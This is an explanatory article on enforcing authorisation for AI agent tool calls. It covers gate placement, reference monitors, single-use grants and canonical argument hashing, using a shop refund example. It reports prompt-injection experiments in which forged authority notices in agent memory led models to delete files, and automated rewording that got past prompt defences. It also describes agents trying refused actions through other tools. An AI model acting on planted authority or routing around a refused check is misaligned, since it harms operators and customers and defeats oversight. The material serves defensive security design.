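# Binding and Advisory Enforcement of AI Agent Tool Calls: Single-Use Grants and Direct Tool Access

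## What makes a tool gate advisory or binding

An AI agent combines a language model with software that lets the model take actions such as looking up an order, sending an email, deleting a file, or paying a supplier. The model produces only text, so it acts through tools, which are functions that other software runs when the model outputs a request for them. Because some of these actions cost money or are irreversible, many deployments add a gate, the component that determines whether a proposed tool call may run.

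Enforcement is binding if the action cannot happen without the gate's permission, and advisory if the agent's software can produce the same result without it. The two look alike in normal operation because a refused call usually does not run under either. They behave differently when a developer forgets a check, a retry takes a different path, or hostile text steers the model towards an action nobody wanted. One way to make a gate binding is the single-use grant, an unforgeable permission for one specified call that the receiving software accepts only once.

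### From model output to effect

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation broadly, as any request made through a model that causes a system outside the model to read, write, compute, transmit or otherwise act on information. This includes both reading a customer's record and paying the customer.

A developer gives the model a list of tools, with a name, a description and the expected arguments for each. The model emits a structured block containing one tool name and a set of arguments. The agent runtime, the software that runs the model in a loop, parses the block and passes it to the matching tool adapter. The adapter turns the call into a request to a service, a file system or a device, and usually adds the address and credential that the service expects. The result goes back to the model as text, and the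 loop continues. The call's effect is the change or disclosure it produces outside the model.

Take a shop with a customer support agent. A customer asks for her money back on order 4471, and the agent proposes a refund of 120 euros to her original card:

```
name:       refund_create
arguments:  order = 4471
            amount = 120.00
            currency = EUR
            destination = original_card
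```

The shop's payment service carries out refunds and has an ordinary API key, a secret string that a program sends with its request to show that it may use the shop's account. Surapani and colleagues class such keys as bearer secrets, meaning that possession is enough to use them and the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised runtime that sends the same key.

So far no money has moved. What happens next depends on the runtime's dispatch loop, which Das (2026), in *tool_use Is Not invoke()*, reduces to three lines. With slightly different names they are:

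```
for call in model_output.tool_calls:
    result = tools[call.name](**call.arguments)
    append_result(call.id, result)
```

The second line runs whatever the model printed. If the model printed 1200.00 instead of 120.00, the adapter would request a refund of 1,200 euros. A format check would not catch the error, since both amounts are valid numbers. A runtime that repeats the line after a timeout may also pay the refund twice. Das concludes that the loop is correct only if the model's output is itself a permission, and he denies that it is.

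Das has a stake in this, since his text cites his own patent filing. The text is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and the body has not endorsed it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) also supports his description of the loop. It audited default paths in LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, which are frameworks for building agents, and in the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment company. Those defaults leave the authorisation decision to whoever integrates the tools. In the paper's demonstration, an unguarded framework carried out an unauthorised payout against a mock payment system, while a gate in front of the tool refused the identical call. This shows that the gap exists in the defaults but does not measure how many integrators leave it open.

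A gate has to act before the effect, so it matters when the effect occurs. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) places it at the commit point, after which the tool can no longer revoke the action on its own. An email reaches this point when the mail system accepts it for delivery, and a payment does when the capture request goes through. Submitting a request to a gate happens earlier and changes nothing outside. For order 4471, the commit point is when the payment service accepts the refund request. *AgentBouncer* (2026) presents a design that checks an agent's operating-system calls before they run, and contrasts it with systems that observe events and react afterwards. An alert sent after a wrong refund may help the shop recover the money, but it can't prevent the refund.

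### The removal test

Suppose the shop adds a gate to its loop:

```
for call in model_output.tool_calls:
    if gate.allows(call):
        result = tools[call.name](**call.arguments)
    else:
        result = "refused"
    append_result(call.id, result)
```

A gate is advisory if the effect can still occur when the gate is removed or its answer is ignored. Here the `if` is the only check between the model's output and the refund. Without it, the adapter, which has the API key, sends the refund as before. The gate is therefore advisory, however good its rules are and however rarely it errs, because no later step requires its answer.

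Now suppose the adapter refuses every refund that arrives without a permission, and the runtime cannot create that permission itself. Deleting the `if` no longer lets the refund through, because the adapter rejects the call. The gate is binding, but only if the runtime has no other way to pay. If the runtime's configuration contains a copy of the API key, the runtime can bypass the adapter and send the refund straight to the payment service. The removal test must therefore cover every route to the effect. Das acknowledges this limit in his own design, writing that an application's enforcement function should not count as the ultimate security boundary. He lists other paths to the same consequence, including direct calls to a service, subprocesses, cached credentials and retries.

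A rule in the agent's instructions ("never refund more than 100 euros") fails the test because the model can still make the call. Leong (2026) explains in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* why rewording the rule does not fix this. The developer's instructions, the agent's stored memory and the output of its tools all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, so an attacker who can write to the memory can also write a claim of authority there. Leong planted a forged notice of elevated access in the memory of simulated file-management agents. With one fixed wording of the notice, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro called the deletion tool in 100% of 150 trials, compared with 0%, 36% and 62% respectively when the notice lacked its authority header.

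That was close to a worst case. The developer's instructions in those trials did not forbid deletion. Across 50 wordings and 29 model endpoints, the average rate was 1.21% under the counting rule Leong set beforehand and 12.9% under a broader rule he chose after seeing the data. In a separate test with new wordings and instructions that did forbid deletion, the average was 1.76%. Instructions and training probably reduce the number of bad calls that reach a gate, and Surapani and colleagues value them for this reason. But they only influence how a model tends to behave, and someone who writes enough notices can look for wording that works.

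Controls that look like barriers can fail the test too, so a label such as "approval required" doesn't show that a gate is binding. Khan, an independent researcher who also offers a replacement gate, examined six open-source agent frameworks, five of which ship an approval step that pauses before a sensitive action. In all five, when the approval step ran in parallel with another action, the framework paused only the branch with the approval step. The other action took effect during the pause, so a person who then clicked "reject" was too late to stop it. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs in which live models drove unmodified frameworks. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the problem did not occur, so the 215 runs don't indicate an everyday failure rate.

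### A binding gate can enforce a bad policy

Whether a gate binds does not depend on whether its rules are right. If the shop's policy allows any refund on any order, a binding gate will let through a refund of 1,200 euros on order 4471. *Agenra* (2026) presents a language for writing agent policies and a checker for enforcing them, and states that the checker cannot enforce a rule that is missing from the policy. A correct rule can also produce a wrong result, for example when it requires the checker to look up an address in a directory that an attacker has altered.

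An advisory gate may have an excellent policy, tested against thousands of past refunds, and still prevent nothing once a script calls the payment service directly. Binding enforcement closes every route around the gate, but it does not correct bad rules. It also does not prevent the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own valid authority on behalf of the wrong party.

### Reference monitors, complete mediation and capabilities

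Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of a panel for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel was concerned about malicious users who already had legitimate access and could run their own programs, whereas the usual defence was to keep outsiders away from the machine. A tool-using agent is in a similar position to these users because its operator has deliberately given it access.

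The panel proposed a reference monitor. Every time a program tries to reach another program, a piece of data or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the requesting program may do. Anderson set three requirements for it.

- It must be tamper-proof. In the shop, the agent's software must not be able to edit the refund policy or manufacture approvals.
- The system must always invoke it. Every refund has to pass the check, including those that start in a retry queue or an administrator's script.
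- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson argued that, under the second requirement, any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the other two requirements itself. An agent runtime that holds the payment key is such a program, so the shop would have to show that the whole runtime, including its plug-ins and libraries, is tamper-proof and small enough to verify. Anderson's example was a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own memory but suspended that check while the operating system worked on the program's behalf. The operating system could not qualify as the monitor because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyse fully.

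Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), turned the second requirement into a design principle called complete mediation, under which the system checks every access to every object for authority. They extended it beyond normal operation to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and they warned against reusing the result of an earlier check. Their companion principle of fail-safe defaults denies access unless there is a reason to grant it. A gate that follows this principle fails closed, so a call does not run if its check times out or cannot finish. They pictured protection as an impenetrable wall with one guarded door. An advisory gate has the guard but not the wall, so calls can reach the tool without being checked.

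Designers of agent systems now claim these properties for their own gates, but they always attach a condition to the claim of complete mediation. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a gate that runs as a separate process between the model's software and its tools and receives every call on that path. The paper claims complete mediation only for deployments with no other path to the tools. Khan attaches the same condition to his replacement gate. No gate can meet this condition by itself, because whether another path exists depends on how keys, networks and permissions are set up in the particular deployment.

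The third inherited idea is the capability, which dates from the 1960s. In early designs for shared computers, each computation ran with a list of capabilities, and each entry identified one object and the actions the computation could perform on it. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a capability as an unforgeable ticket that, when presented, proves the holder may have access. The system therefore does not need to look up who the holder is.

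In the refund example, the single-use grant is a narrow capability that permits one refund of 120 euros on order 4471 to the original card. The ordinary API key is a much wider capability that permits every refund the account can make until somebody revokes it. A runtime with the key in its memory already has permission to make the refund, regardless of the gate's decision.

### What a binding gate has to withstand

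The model can go wrong by making a mistake, following text that an attacker planted in something it reads, or pursuing its task beyond the authority anyone gave it. The runtime can go wrong if an administrator has misconfigured it or an attacker controls it.

| Failure | Example | What a binding gate must ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken model | It proposes 1,200 euros in place of 120 | No refund without permission for 1,200 euros |
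| Misled model | A customer's message contains an instruction to refund a different card | No refund to that card without permission |
| Model exceeds its authority | After a refusal, it tries the refund through another tool | The other tool offers no way around the gate |
| Misconfigured runtime | An update drops the call to the gate | The adapter refuses the refund |
| Compromised runtime | An attacker runs code inside it | That code can neither create a permission nor reach the payment service without one |

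The gate does not have to determine why an agent proposed a call, which nobody can reliably infer from the call itself. Surapani and colleagues assume that models are unreliable subjects for authorisation, but not that they are malicious, and treat a model's output as an input to the decision. The *Agenra* checker has to block calls that violate the policy even when the agent proposes them deliberately.

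The last two rows have stricter requirements. A check inside the runtime can bind the model if the model has no tool for running code or changing the runtime, but it is still only advisory for the runtime itself. To withstand a compromised runtime, the check and the payment credential must be where the runtime cannot read or alter them. Published tests often assume a weaker attacker. Leong's attacker can write to the agent's memory and influence tool results, but has no cryptographic keys and cannot modify the external software that performs the check. Stopping that attacker is good evidence that a check binds a misled model, but little evidence that it would withstand a compromised runtime.

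Even under full binding, a compromised runtime can withhold a refund that the customer is owed, or request one that the policy permits but no customer asked for. Full binding also requires the gate, the issuer that creates the grants, the adapter and the payment service to remain trustworthy. Anderson's reference monitor similarly presupposed reliable user identification, physical security and protected communications, and left each to other measures.

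## Choosing where the check runs

Suppose the shop wants to require a manager's approval for refunds above 100 euros. It can put the check in six places between the model and the payment service, and the rule's wording may be the same in all of them. The table lists these places in order of distance from the model. "Direct access" means having both a working payment credential and a network path to the payment service.

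| Placement | Who can skip it | What compromise defeats it | Cost to install |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The model | Any text that sways the model | A sentence |
| Hook or library in the runtime | Runtime code that does not call it | The runtime | A plug-in or wrapper for each runtime |
| Decision service that the runtime asks | A runtime that does not ask, or ignores the answer | The runtime or the service | A service to operate, plus the code that calls it |
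| Gateway that forwards the call | Anything with direct access | The gateway | A service in the path of every call, which also holds the credentials |
| Tool adapter that demands a grant | Anything with direct access | The adapter or the issuer | An issuer, a grant format and a change to every adapter |
| Target service that demands a grant | Only callers that the service exempts | The service or the issuer | A change to the service itself |

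### An instruction in the prompt

A check written as a sentence in the model's instructions takes almost no effort to add, but it fails the removal test. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) also says that an approval gate written into the instructions is not equivalent to one that separate software enforces.

How well such instructions work varies widely. In one of Leong's runs, with 100 trials per condition, prompt defences cut GPT-4.1-mini's unwanted deletions from 100% to 1% and brought those of GPT-5.1, GPT-5-nano and Gemini-2.5-Pro to zero. In a separate test, a second language model rewrote the malicious request without seeing the text of the defence. Within 50 queries it found a wording that got past GPT-4.1-mini's strongest single prompt defence every time. A similar attacker had no success against Claude-Sonnet-5 in 900 queries.

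The tone of a request also affects whether a model complies. GPT-5.5 refused a notice full of override language in all 119 recorded trials, but it carried out the deletion in 84% of 150 trials when the request was a calm line about routine maintenance with no claim of authority. Results also vary between backends serving the same model name. With the instructions and type of attack held fixed, GPT-4.1 ran the deletion in 1 of 126 trials on one of the provider's backends and in 16 of 74 on another. The shop could therefore test its prompt carefully and still not know how well it will work after the wording of a request or the backend changes.

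A more elaborate design puts a cryptographic token in the prompt and tells the model that risky calls require one. Leong built a signed, expiring token of this kind and calls it advisory because the model may ignore it. He paired it with a check in the execution layer, the software that dispatches the model's calls. The check blocks any high-risk call without a valid token.

Leong tested what that check has to stop by placing a forged record in the models' context and counting how often they attempted a forbidden deletion, with between 316 and 450 trials per condition. GPT-4.1-mini attempted it in 99.4% of trials, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 in 100%, and Claude-Haiku-4-5 in none. No deletion ran without a token, but Leong points out that this is true by construction, because the dispatcher rejects every call that lacks one. Authorised deletions still went through in 97.5% to 98.2% of trials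 for the three models that attempted deletions.

The attempt rates probably don't show that models defy a token rule they have been given. Leong's revised paper labels the rates "ungated", which suggests that they describe behaviour without the gate. It also drops the original table because that table mixed attempts with executions. Claude-Haiku-4-5 never tried the deletion, so its trials don't test the gate. The revision withdraws several claims of the first version, *Recognition Without Enforcement*, including that models had recognised forged authority and acted on it anyway.

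The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that if software checks the token before dispatch, the model's output alone cannot authorise the call, however persuasive the forged record. This protection does not cover a compromised runtime. The prototype keeps its signing keys inside the running process, and in a later sandbox evaluation the runtime issues the tokens, so an attacker who controls that process could also issue tokens.

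### A hook or library inside the runtime

A hook is a point in the runtime's loop where a developer can attach code that runs before each tool call. A developer can also wrap the tools in a library that does this. Either one receives the tool's name and every argument just before dispatch, and usually has access to the conversation too. Neither runs when a retry routine calls the adapter directly.

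The frameworks that *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* audited leave this check to the developer. By default they control which tools a model may use, but not whether one particular call, with its particular arguments, may run:

- LangChain looks up the tool that the model named and runs it, and LangGraph does much the same. The shared code usually checks the format of the arguments, but no default step compares their values with a policy.
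- LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and passes on the model's arguments. If the tool doesn't exist, the model receives a "not found" result and no security event follows.
- The Stripe Agent Toolkit lets the developer restrict the list of actions and the scope of the API key. Within those limits it forwards the amount, currency, customer and other values that the model supplied.

Developers can add human approval to LangChain and LlamaIndex themselves. The audit covers public source code at fixed versions, so later releases may differ. It does not cover what Stripe's remote service checks.

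The same paper proposes a gate called ScopeGate to address this gap. For each call, ScopeGate checks that the policy lists the tool and that restricted arguments, such as the destination account, are on an approved list. For payments, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling. Some actions also need an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request. If a check fails or an error occurs, ScopeGate refuses the call.

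The test suite contained 48 hostile inputs, including lookalike letters, invisible characters, altered tool names, wrong data types and strange amounts. The final version let none of them through. An earlier prototype had failed the suite because it accepted "NaN", a value that means "not a number". Comparisons with NaN are normally false, so a rule that refuses amounts greater than the ceiling lets NaN through. The corrected rule accepts an amount only if it lies within the permitted range, so it rejects NaN.

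In a second test, a GLM-5.2 model received the gate's reasons for refusal and tried again over 40 rounds. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorised attempts and allowed two harmless calls. The other nine rounds produced malformed output. ScopeGate also allowed all ten calls in a separate set of legitimate calls.

These are good results for the decision logic, though the gate's designer ran the tests. They don't test whether the gate can be bypassed, because the attacker controls only text and every hostile input reaches the gate. The paper evaluates ScopeGate only as a library inside the application. According to the paper, the same logic could run in a proxy on the same machine or in a central gateway and be equally secure, as long as all consequential calls pass through it and the model cannot influence the policy. But the placements differ in whether all consequential calls pass through the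 gate.

Several current products offer hooks of this kind. In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) presents the Open Agent Passport, a specification for checking calls against a signed statement of what an agent may do. Its listed integrations include the `PreToolUse` hook in the coding tool Claude Code, the `beforeShellExecution` hook in the coding tool Cursor, and LangChain's `on_tool_start` callback. All three belong in the runtime row of the table. Uchibeke claims that a call cannot run without an "allow" decision, which assumes that the runtime calls the hook. The design explicitly does not defend against a compromised runtime.

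The sources for the LangChain entry appear to conflict. Uchibeke describes the callback as a point where the call waits for a decision, but according to the framework audit, callbacks are a means of observation and their return values cannot veto a call. Both may be right if the integration stops the call another way, such as by raising an error that the framework does not suppress. A developer can test a given installation by making the callback refuse every call and checking whether a test refund still goes through.

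Uchibeke, who works at APort Technologies, also reports a public contest with a prize of $5,000. When the policy was permissive, attackers managed to manipulate the model in 74.6% of cases. When it was restrictive, a similar group of attackers failed in all 879 attempts. The contest compared two policies, so it shows what a strict rule at a hook can do against people who manipulate a model. It doesn't measure how much protection the hook gives once someone controls the runtime.

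### A decision service that the runtime asks

The shop can move the policy to a decision service on another machine. The runtime sends the proposed refund to the service, waits for "allow" or "deny", and carries out the call itself if the answer is "allow".

The system in *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) works this way by default. Its policy database sits on infrastructure the agent has no credentials for, so an attacker on the agent's machine cannot rewrite the refund limit or read the rules to look for gaps. The system returns a denial as a protocol error, so the runtime can't mistake it for a tool's result.

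That last measure helps against accidents, but a compromised runtime that still has the payment key can ignore the error and send the refund anyway. Moving the decision to another machine protects the rules and the record of decisions, but it doesn't remove the runtime's ability to make the payment. The Open Agent Passport, which can pair a hook with a cloud service, has the same weakness in the runtime.

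The check probably adds little delay. Uchibeke measured a median decision time of 53 milliseconds over 1,000 runs. Kodathala reports at most 0.03 milliseconds of added decision time, and Muruaga reports 0.24 milliseconds at the 99th percentile on an idle machine. The set-ups differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the designs, but all of these times are short compared with the time a language model usually needs to produce a call.

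Outages are a bigger concern, because if the service fails closed, an outage stops every refund that needs a decision. The Open Agent Passport denies calls when its service is unavailable, but it lets operators allow them instead during development or migration. If someone forgets to switch that setting back, calls will go through unchecked during the next outage, though the audit log will record the override.

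### A gateway that forwards the call

A gateway both decides whether to allow a call and carries it out. The runtime sends it the proposed refund, and the gateway checks the policy, attaches the payment credential, contacts the payment service and returns the result. Kodathala's system has an optional mode that does this. If the gateway refuses, the runtime has no means of completing the refund itself.

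This is the first placement that can be binding against a compromised runtime, if the runtime keeps no key of its own. Models can also bypass the gateway when its tools overlap with the runtime's. Kodathala found that models used the runtimes' built-in tools and never consulted the gateway.

Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios. Without the gateway, the fully evaluated models refused 38% to 100% of the attacks, and with it no attack succeeded. His guarantee covers only calls that pass through the gateway. In the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in agents' tasks, the gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker and one legitimate payment to a new recipient. The same rule would also have blocked that payment if it had run somewhere else.

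The gateway becomes a valuable target because it holds credentials for many tools. Muruaga lists what must remain trustworthy when enforcement sits in a gateway outside the model: the identity provider, the component that makes decisions, the gateway, the signed policy, the approval service and the store of audit records. His threat model assumes that the attacker cannot compromise any of these. That is a lot for a small organization to secure, but these components don't have to run a model or execute code that a model wrote, so they are easier to defend than an agent runtime.

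### Why hooks rank high in one paper and low in another

In *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, Wang (2026) ranks ways of attaching controls to an agent by how deeply they intercept its actions. Hooks around the agent's tool calls and code embedded in its runtime both rate as "strong". A gateway rates as "moderate", as does an adapter that receives structured events from the agent's session. A bridge to a managed platform rates as "selective", because the remote platform still controls part of the execution. An observer that receives reports afterwards rates as "weak".

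Kodathala nearly reverses the top of this ranking. He argues that when a process is compromised, any permission system inside it is compromised too, so authorisation must happen in a separate trust domain, meaning a system that an attacker does not control just by controlling the agent.

Wang's ranking concerns how much of an action a control can observe and whether it can intervene before the action takes effect. The criteria are whether the check runs before the action, whether an approval can actually pause it, whether the record preserves session and tool identities, and how complete that record is. They don't cover Kodathala's main concern, which is that an agent process could switch the check off.

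The refund example supports both views. A hook in the runtime has access to the conversation that led to the refund, so it can detect that the customer asked about order 4471 while the model proposed a refund on order 4417. A gateway receives only the request and whatever context the runtime attaches, and a compromised runtime can attach false context. In Kodathala's design, users sign their messages, and each tool call must refer to the latest verified message. The gateway can then establish whose message the call refers to without relying on the runtime, but not whether that customer wanted the refund.

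Even a hook can miss some requests. Uchibeke cites NVIDIA guidance that an application loses visibility once control passes to a subprocess. If an agent may run scripts, the hook can check the command that starts a script but not the request that the script sends to the payment service. A gateway that every request must pass through could check that request. So "strong" in Wang's sense fits calls to named tools better than it fits a general command line.

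Wang also sorts approvals into four classes by whether they could have stopped the action. In the strongest class, the governing system or a control attached to it can pause the call before it has any effect. In another, a separate control at the runtime layer enforced the decision. The other two cover execution without a hard review gate and evidence that arrives only afterwards. These classes help a manager tell whether an action logged as "approved" could have been stopped. However, the strongest class can include both a hook inside the runtime and a gateway on another machine, and a compromised runtime can remove only the hook. An organization that uses Wang's labels should also record which process an attacker would have to compromise to remove the check.

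The ratings are based on the design of each attachment mode. Wang's benchmark of 96 recorded traces tests how consistently the system routes actions and whether its proofs stay stable, but it includes no attempts to disable the controls.

### Demanding a grant at the adapter or the service

Both remaining placements separate the decision from its enforcement. The issuer applies the refund policy, or waits for the manager to approve, and then creates a grant. Another component acts only if it has that grant.

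If that component is the tool adapter, it holds the payment key and checks that each call comes with a valid grant for exactly that refund. It does not need to contain the refund policy or the rules for who counts as a manager. This keeps it small, which is Anderson's third requirement for a reference monitor. The separation also suits slow approvals, since a manager can approve the refund the next morning and the adapter can act on the grant when it arrives.

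An ordinary gateway protects only the calls that pass through it. If a retry queue reaches the adapter behind the gateway by another path, an adapter that trusts its callers will pay the refund. Requiring a grant at the adapter blocks the retry whichever path it takes. But if the adapter is a library inside the runtime, it protects the refund only until somebody replaces the library or reads the payment key out of memory.

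Anyone with another working key can still bypass the adapter by contacting the payment service directly. If the service itself requires a grant for the specific order, amount and card, a stolen API key is no longer enough to make a refund. Every ordinary route ends at the service, so the shop no longer has to find them all. The remaining gaps are exceptions that the service allows, such as an administrator's console or an old client that nobody has updated.

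The shop can add this check to systems it runs, such as its own order database, but not to an outside payment company's service. Stripe's restricted keys are a partial substitute. They limit which operations a key may perform but, as the framework audit notes, they don't authorise each transaction. The shop can still give the runtime a key that cannot make refunds and keep the key that can in the adapter.

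### Matching the placement to the agent

A hook may be enough for a support agent that can only look up orders and issue small refunds, if the shop accepts the risk that a bug or an intruder in the runtime could bypass the check.

A coding agent that runs shell commands needs more than a hook. If its commands run under the same user account as the runtime, they may be able to edit the hook's settings, read the runtime's keys or start a program that bypasses the hook. On such a machine, the check for an irreversible action should run in a gateway, an adapter or a target service that the agent's account cannot alter.

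A system can also combine placements. The hook can send the issuer the conversation and the proposed refund, and the adapter can require the resulting grant. If an update removes the hook, the issuer creates no grant and the adapter refuses the refund, so the mistake leads to a customer complaint instead of an unauthorised payment. A compromised runtime could still send the issuer a false account of the conversation, so the issuer should take the order total and the original card from the shop's own records.

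## Writing a grant for one exact call

The shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above 100 euros, so the refund of 120 euros on order 4471 needs one. Once the manager approves it, the issuer records what she approved in a grant for the tool adapter. If the grant recorded only "refund approved", a compromised runtime could attach it to a refund of 1,200 euros, to another customer's order or to a different card. Each field in the table rules out one such substitution.

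| Field | Value for order 4471 | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The shop's refund issuer | A component that approves newsletters could approve refunds |
| Requesting user | The customer who placed the order | One customer's approval could serve another customer's request |
| Agent and session | The support agent, in this chat | Another agent, or a later chat, could use the grant |
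| Tool and function | The payment tool, `refund_create` | Approval to look up a payment could authorise a payout |
| Argument digest | A hash of the order, amount, currency and card | 120 euros could become 1,200 |
| Destination | The card that paid for the order | The money could go to someone else |
| Intended adapter | The shop's refund adapter | A second adapter could accept a copy of a used grant |
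| Policy version | Version 42 | An approval could outlive the rule that allowed it |
| Expiry | One minute after issue | A forgotten or stolen grant could turn up weeks later |
| Nonce | A random identifier | A copy could pay the same refund twice |

The user, agent and session fields give weaker protection than the others because the adapter often has to rely on the runtime to report them. Wang (2026) describes a system of signed single-use passes in *ZeroGate* and acknowledges that comparing these fields does not authenticate whoever presents the pass. A compromised runtime could falsely report that it is acting in the right chat, but it still could not change the refund.

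Some designs add a field for the facts behind the approval. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes a token with a hash of the action, a policy version, an expiry and a hash of the data the decision relied on. If that data has changed, the token no longer works for the original action. In the shop, this would invalidate the grant if a colleague had already refunded half the order by phone. OAuth tokens, the usual credentials for delegated access to web services, normally have no argument digest and work for many calls.

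### The candidate act in Das's draft

*Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026) gives an unusually complete list of fields. Like Das's other draft, it is an unendorsed individual Internet-Draft related to his own patent applications. It contains data formats and pseudocode but no test results.

In this design the runtime does not execute the model's output. It turns the output into an object called an `AgentCandidateAct` and submits that object to the issuer. The object has most of the fields in the table above, and several more that help the issuer decide. For the refund, the additional parts might look like this:

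```
"purpose":  {"purpose_id": "refund",
             "declared_purpose": "Refund order 4471"},
"consequence_class": "FINANCIAL",
"instruction_provenance": {"source_type": "user"},
"agent":    {"agent_id": "support-agent",
             "runtime_id": "shop-runtime-1",
             "delegation_depth": 0},
"policy_state": {"policy_epoch": 42,
                 "authority_epoch": 3,
                 "revocation_epoch": 7}
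```

The provenance field records whether the instruction came from a user, a retrieved document, a tool's output or another agent. Delegation depth counts how many times one agent has passed the task to another. The epochs are counters that go up when the rules change or someone withdraws permissions. The adapter refuses any grant that carries an old counter value, so the shop can cancel every unused grant at once by raising the revocation counter.

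If the issuer approves, it creates a short-lived grant with a hash of the whole candidate act. The argument digest is inside the act, so the grant covers the arguments too. Das's sample grant lasts nine seconds. The adapter receives the act, the grant and the actual arguments, and has to confirm that all three agree before it runs the call. Das sets these limits on what a grant can authorise:

- A grant for one argument digest does not cover another, even for the same function. One of his examples is a refund approved at 12.00, which must not authorise 1,200.00.
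- A grant for one function does not cover another function on the same server.
- A grant for one adapter does not work at another, so permission for a tool call cannot become permission for a shell command.
- A grant for an agent acting directly does not automatically cover an agent two handoffs away.
- A grant issued before a revocation fails after it.

These rules stop anyone from changing the act after approval, but they do not ensure that its contents are true. In the pseudocode, the runtime fills in the purpose, the provenance and the consequence class. A compromised runtime could label an instruction from a poisoned document as coming from the user, and the hash would preserve the false label. The issuer should therefore determine the consequence class from its own list of tools, and treat the provenance as unverified unless another source confirms it.

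The data format is also looser than the rules in the text. Das requires a recipient for every payment, but the format makes the whole destination field optional, so a payment with no recipient would pass a format check. A shop that adopts the format should make the field mandatory for refunds.

The adapter's destination check in the pseudocode also has a gap. It compares the destination in the candidate act with the one in the grant, and both date from approval. Suppose the arguments contain only the label `original_card`, and an attacker changes the card stored under that label after the manager approves. Because the label is the same, the argument digest and the two recorded destinations still match, and the refund would go to the attacker's card. To prevent this, the issuer can look up the card in the shop's payment records and put its identifier into the arguments before anyone computes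 the digest.

### Why one call can have several digests

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a short, fixed-length value. Changing a single character gives a completely different value, which is why a hash can reveal a changed amount. But the value also changes when the difference has no meaning. These two lines describe the same refund in JSON, a common text format for structured data, yet their hashes differ:

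```
{"order": "4471", "amount": 120.00}
{"amount":120,"order":"4471"}
```

If the issuer hashes the first line and the adapter hashes the second, the adapter will refuse a refund that the manager approved. Both need a canonical form, meaning one agreed way to write any given set of arguments. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, define one, published as RFC 8785. It is an informational document and not an internet standard, though several open-source libraries implement it. The procedure has five steps:

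1. Check the input. No object may contain the same name twice, because programs disagree about which copy counts. All text must be valid Unicode, and all numbers must fit the common 64-bit floating-point format.
2. Remove the spaces and line breaks between elements.
3. Write each value in one fixed way. The numbers `120.00`, `120.0` and `1.2e2` all become `120`. NaN, the value that got past ScopeGate's early prototype, causes an error.
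4. Sort the names in every object, including nested ones. The order of items in a list stays as it is, since it may carry meaning.
5. Encode the result as UTF-8 bytes, which are then ready for hashing.

This settles key order, spacing and number format, but the shop still has to make several decisions of its own.

Money is one of them. Floating-point numbers cannot represent most decimal amounts exactly, so Rundgren and colleagues want applications to write such values as text. The third step then no longer helps, because `"120.00"` and `"120"` are different texts with different hashes, so the shop needs its own rule, such as always writing two decimal places.

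Long identifiers can cause a more serious error. A program that reads order number 9007199254740993 as a floating-point number silently rounds it to 9007199254740992. The two orders then have the same digest, so a grant for one would also match the other. Writing order numbers as text avoids this too.

Unicode can encode some letters, such as "é", either as a single character or as a base letter followed by a separate accent. JCS deliberately leaves such text unchanged, so the two encodings produce different digests. If a component between the issuer and the adapter converts the customer's name from one encoding to the other, the adapter will refuse the call. Parsers that convert text into dates or large numbers create a similar problem, for example by turning `"055"` into `"55"`.

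JSON has no mechanism for default values, so a digest of the arguments does not cover a value they omit. Suppose the arguments omit the currency, and the adapter fills in the account's default after checking the digest. If somebody changes that default from euros to pounds, the digest still matches but the customer receives a different sum. The issuer should fill in every default before it computes the digest, and the adapter should refuse a call with a missing value.

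Most of these mistakes make the adapter refuse a legitimate refund, which is annoying but safe. Rounded order numbers and late defaults are worse because they let a changed refund through.

Agent designs handle this differently. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording which person delegated authority to an agent, uses RFC 8785. Wang uses a custom format with sorted keys and does not claim that it conforms to the RFC. Das's draft allows either JCS or an "implementation-defined" form. Any of these can work within one organization, but an issuer and an adapter from different suppliers would need to agree on the details, so the grant should state which form it uses.

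### Faramesh and actions that mean the same thing

JCS makes two spellings of the same data identical, but it treats "deploy" and "release" as different words. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) proposes a canonical form based on what an action does. Its authorisation layer, also called Faramesh, converts every proposed call into a canonical action with seven fields: actor, target, operation, resource, parameters, context and "blast radius", which classifies how much the action could affect.

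The conversion discards the model's explanations, fills in default values, replaces synonyms with words from a fixed list and puts the fields in a fixed order. In one of Fatmi's examples, a call to deploy the payments service to "prod" and a call to release it to "production" become the same canonical action with the same hash. One policy rule therefore covers both, and a model whose "deploy" call was refused can't get around the refusal by proposing a "release" instead. If Faramesh permits the action, it signs an approval for that hash, and the component that executes the action must reject any request without one.

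Deciding which differences between calls matter is harder than sorting keys. In Fatmi's sample trace, emails with the bodies "ok" and "ok " have the same hash. The extra space is harmless in an email but could matter in a password, a file or a shell command. If the adapter checks the canonical version and then sends the original, the grant covers requests that nobody reviewed. The adapter avoids this by sending the canonical version instead.

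Fatmi also uses the hash to suppress duplicates. In a test with a million copies of one request, the request never ran twice. But a customer may be owed two refunds of 20 euros on the same order, and these would have the same hash unless some field distinguished them. A nonce lets the issuer approve both without allowing either to run twice.

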